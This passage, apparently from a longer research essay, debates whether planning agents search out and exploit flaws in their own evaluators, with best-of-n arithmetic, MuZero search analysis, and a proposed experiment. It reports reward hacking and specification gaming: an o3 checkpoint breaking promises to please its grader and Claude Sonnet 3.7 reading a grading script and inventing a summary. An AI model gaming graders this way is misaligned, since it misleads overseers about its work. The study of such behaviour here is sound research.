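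Reflection can protect an agent from deceiving itself, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid plans that its value function wrongly rates highly. If an agent considers altering its own mind so that it believes it is rich, its world model predicts a future without money, and its present value function gives that future a low score. But if the value function rates counterfeit money as highly as real money, the agent can predict the consequences of counterfeiting perfectly and still choose it.

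Turner would call the second case a difference in values, not an optimizer's curse. A child who likes mocha isn't searching for errors in the taste of a parent who prefers latte. That distinction is fair from the agent's point of view, but if the true score is the number of real diamonds, the designers' evaluator has an error, and search can make it worse.

Rohin Shah objected that instilling the right values also requires accurate evaluation. If trainers mistakenly reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures. A defender of Turner's view replied that an agent aimed at evaluations must both care about them and have an evaluator that can't be exploited, while an agent that values diamonds only has to acquire that value. Shah thought both problems came from the difficulty of judging an agent's plans correctly. The defender eventually agreed that Turner's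 approach had no obvious advantage, but still considered it more promising.

### Flaws that appear after training

Training can correct the flaws an agent finds, but the proponent expected new ones to appear after deployment. An agent might learn to avoid one kind of liemond and then encounter materials that allow another.

A general habit of looking for exploits might also survive training. In the proponent's sketch, the agent finds a flaw about every 100 training steps and benefits from it for 50 steps, until human labels correct the value network. The labels don't directly penalize the habit that found the flaw, so occasional rewards might sustain it. The objector replied that the habit of making real diamonds would earn rewards more consistently and gain more influence over decisions.

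Which of them is right depends on how training treats failed attempts. Many methods make an action less likely if it turns out worse than expected. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and gains $G$, while a failed attempt loses $L$, the habit grows stronger on average when

$$pG > (1-p)L.$$

If a successful exploit gains an agent 100 times as much as a failed one loses, trying exploits is worthwhile even if only one attempt in 100 succeeds. The worry that an agent would search for flaws in its own evaluator is therefore most plausible for flaws that produce enormous scores, and limiting the size of rewards should help.

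The objector mainly disputed the claim that an agent *will* apply optimization pressure to the flaws in its value function. He agreed that it *could*, but argued that it could direct its efforts towards many other things instead. The weaker claim is hard to deny, but it leaves open how often the agent's planning would reach a flaw.

### What tree search optimizes

Turner argued that reward shapes a trained agent without necessarily becoming its goal. A critic objected that AlphaZero, which plans by search, was an obvious exception. Turner answered that AlphaZero's search relies mainly on learned estimates, and that he would agree with the critic if most of AlphaZero's strength came from searching on the reward directly.

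The critic replied that the system does optimize its reward, because with enough time the tree search finds the true result of the game, however poor the network's estimates are. Go programs of this type give up territory to secure the win when they are ahead, because the search counts only wins and losses. Turner's point applies to short searches and the critic's to very long ones. MuZero searches with a learned model instead of exact rules, so a longer search finds the best plan according to that model, even where the model is wrong.

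The objector accepted that an agent is optimizing its value function if it uses tree search to pick the highest-valued action. He added only that such an agent also needs something to propose the actions. So the two commenters largely agreed about the agent in the original argument.

### When an agent judges its own search

In a comment that Turner's post discusses, Vivek Hebbar suggested how an agent might avoid exploiting errors in its own evaluator. The evaluator is meant to approximate some ideal standard. When the agent considers the plan "search widely and do whatever I rate highest", it recognizes that such a search would find plans it overrates. It therefore gives the plan a low score and doesn't carry it out.

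Turner sees no need for the ideal standard, because an agent that values diamonds can predict that searching this way would produce few of them. Another commenter also doubted that he had an ideal standard. He pointed out that people learn about their own errors from decisions they later regret and from watching others fall for propaganda.

This works only if the agent knows enough about its evaluator's errors. In the earlier example where one candidate in a thousand is broken, an agent that knew this would stop at about 43 candidates. If it assumed the errors were ordinary noise, it would expect more search to keep helping. Bakshi and Bose's calibrated robot planner makes a simple version of this self-assessment, and it did not search when using its worst reward model. But it needed 100 pairs of plans that had been correctly ranked by a source other than that reward model.

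A commenter on Turner's post doubted that capable agents would continue to rely on habits shaped by past rewards. In the commenter's example, the hard-working child moves to a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and he can put off his recorded lessons indefinitely. His school habits no longer help, so he has to make hard work an explicit goal and plan for it. The commenter expected advanced agents to combine such goals into a single one and maximize it, so Goodhart's law would apply again. Another reader replied that existing values would influence this process too, and that few people abandon their ordinary moral commitments when they start thinking about philosophy.

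### Where candidate plans come from

The two sides differ most over how an agent comes up with its candidate plans. In one design the proponent put forward, the agent chooses a possible history $h$ of the world, including its own actions, with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}},$$

where $U$ is its evaluator and $T$ is a temperature. These are the exponential weights of soft best-of-n, applied to every possible history instead of a sample from a reference policy. The objector agreed that $U$ would have to be extremely robust in this design, but he thought it a bad way to plan.

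He preferred an agent that draws plans from a generator trained on past successes and picks the best of them. His analogy was to generate 10,000 images with a model trained on faces and keep the five that a face classifier scores highest. He expected all five to be faces, even though some meaningless patterns would score higher. The proponent agreed that this could be safe, as long as the search was too small for the generator to produce such a pattern.

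The objector's design is best-of-n, with the plan generator as the reference policy. If the evaluator wrongly scores a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the generator's proposals above all the rest, the agent chooses one of them with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, this probability is 0.0005% with 5 proposals, 1% with 10,000 and 63% with a million. An agent that considers only 5 proposals per decision also has a 63% chance of choosing at least one such plan over 200,000 decisions.

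Turner's preliminary pseudocode for a reflective agent can search hard even though it samples only five plan changes at a time. It starts with a plan to do nothing and adopts a change if the predicted result activates the agent's diamond value more strongly, repeating this until it finds no improvement. If it adopts one of five sampled changes in each of ten rounds, it can make a particular sequence of changes up to $5^{10}$, or about 10 million, times as likely as it would be without selection. The agent's safety then depends on the plan generator and on how well the world model predicts when the agent would be fooling itself.

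MuZero, which selects actions in much the same way as AlphaZero, falls between a broad search and one guided by habit. In AlphaZero's selection formula, an untried action whose initial estimate is $\Delta$ below the leading action's gets its first visit after roughly

$$N \approx \left(\frac{\Delta}{c\,P}\right)^2$$

simulations, where $P$ is the policy network's probability for the action and $c$ is the exploration constant. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and $c = 1.25$, that is 1,600 simulations for a 1% action and 160,000 for a 0.1% action. Habit delays the search from reaching unusual actions but doesn't rule them out.

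### Evidence from existing agents

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's policy network steers its search toward action sequences that its model predicts accurately. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In all three, the model's predictions were less accurate for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. They then replaced the policy network's suggestions with equal probabilities for all actions. Without those suggestions, search with the learned model failed completely on the landing task and Breakout, and did much worse than search with the true model on the pole task.

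On the pole and landing tasks, removing the policy's guidance hurt more with the learned model than with the true one, so wasted search can't explain the whole effect. This difference did not appear in Breakout. The pole and landing results support the objector's claim that learned habits can steer a search away from errors. But in all these tests the researchers replaced the value network with simulated play inside the learned model, so they did not measure how search exploits a value network. MuZero's protection comes from its training, and it doesn't reason about its own planning.

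Other evidence challenges the idea that training gives an agent no reason to think about its evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned copies on documents that made opposite claims about what the model's grader rewarded. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded. This grader was outside the model, though, so the result doesn't show that an agent would search for errors in its own value function.

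In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces exploitation, as it should if reflection protects agents. They used eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize an article that was missing. It read the grading script, noticed that the script checked only the format, and invented a summary. All six models with adjustable reasoning exploited the tasks more often at high effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. But every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation, and the two Claude models exploited the tasks most, or tied for most, with no reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore neither reliably protects a model nor consistently makes it search for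 exploits.

A more direct experiment would give several agents the same value function, with a known flaw that they could not reach during training. Some agents would draw plans from learned habits and others would search broadly, each with increasing amounts of computation. The researchers would record how often each agent chose a plan that exploited the flaw. They could then show the agents examples of their own past overestimates and let them decide how widely to search. If the habit-guided agents avoided the flaw even in long searches, or narrowed their searches after seeing their mistakes, that would support Turner. If they exploited the flaw more often as computation grew, that would support the proponent's prediction.
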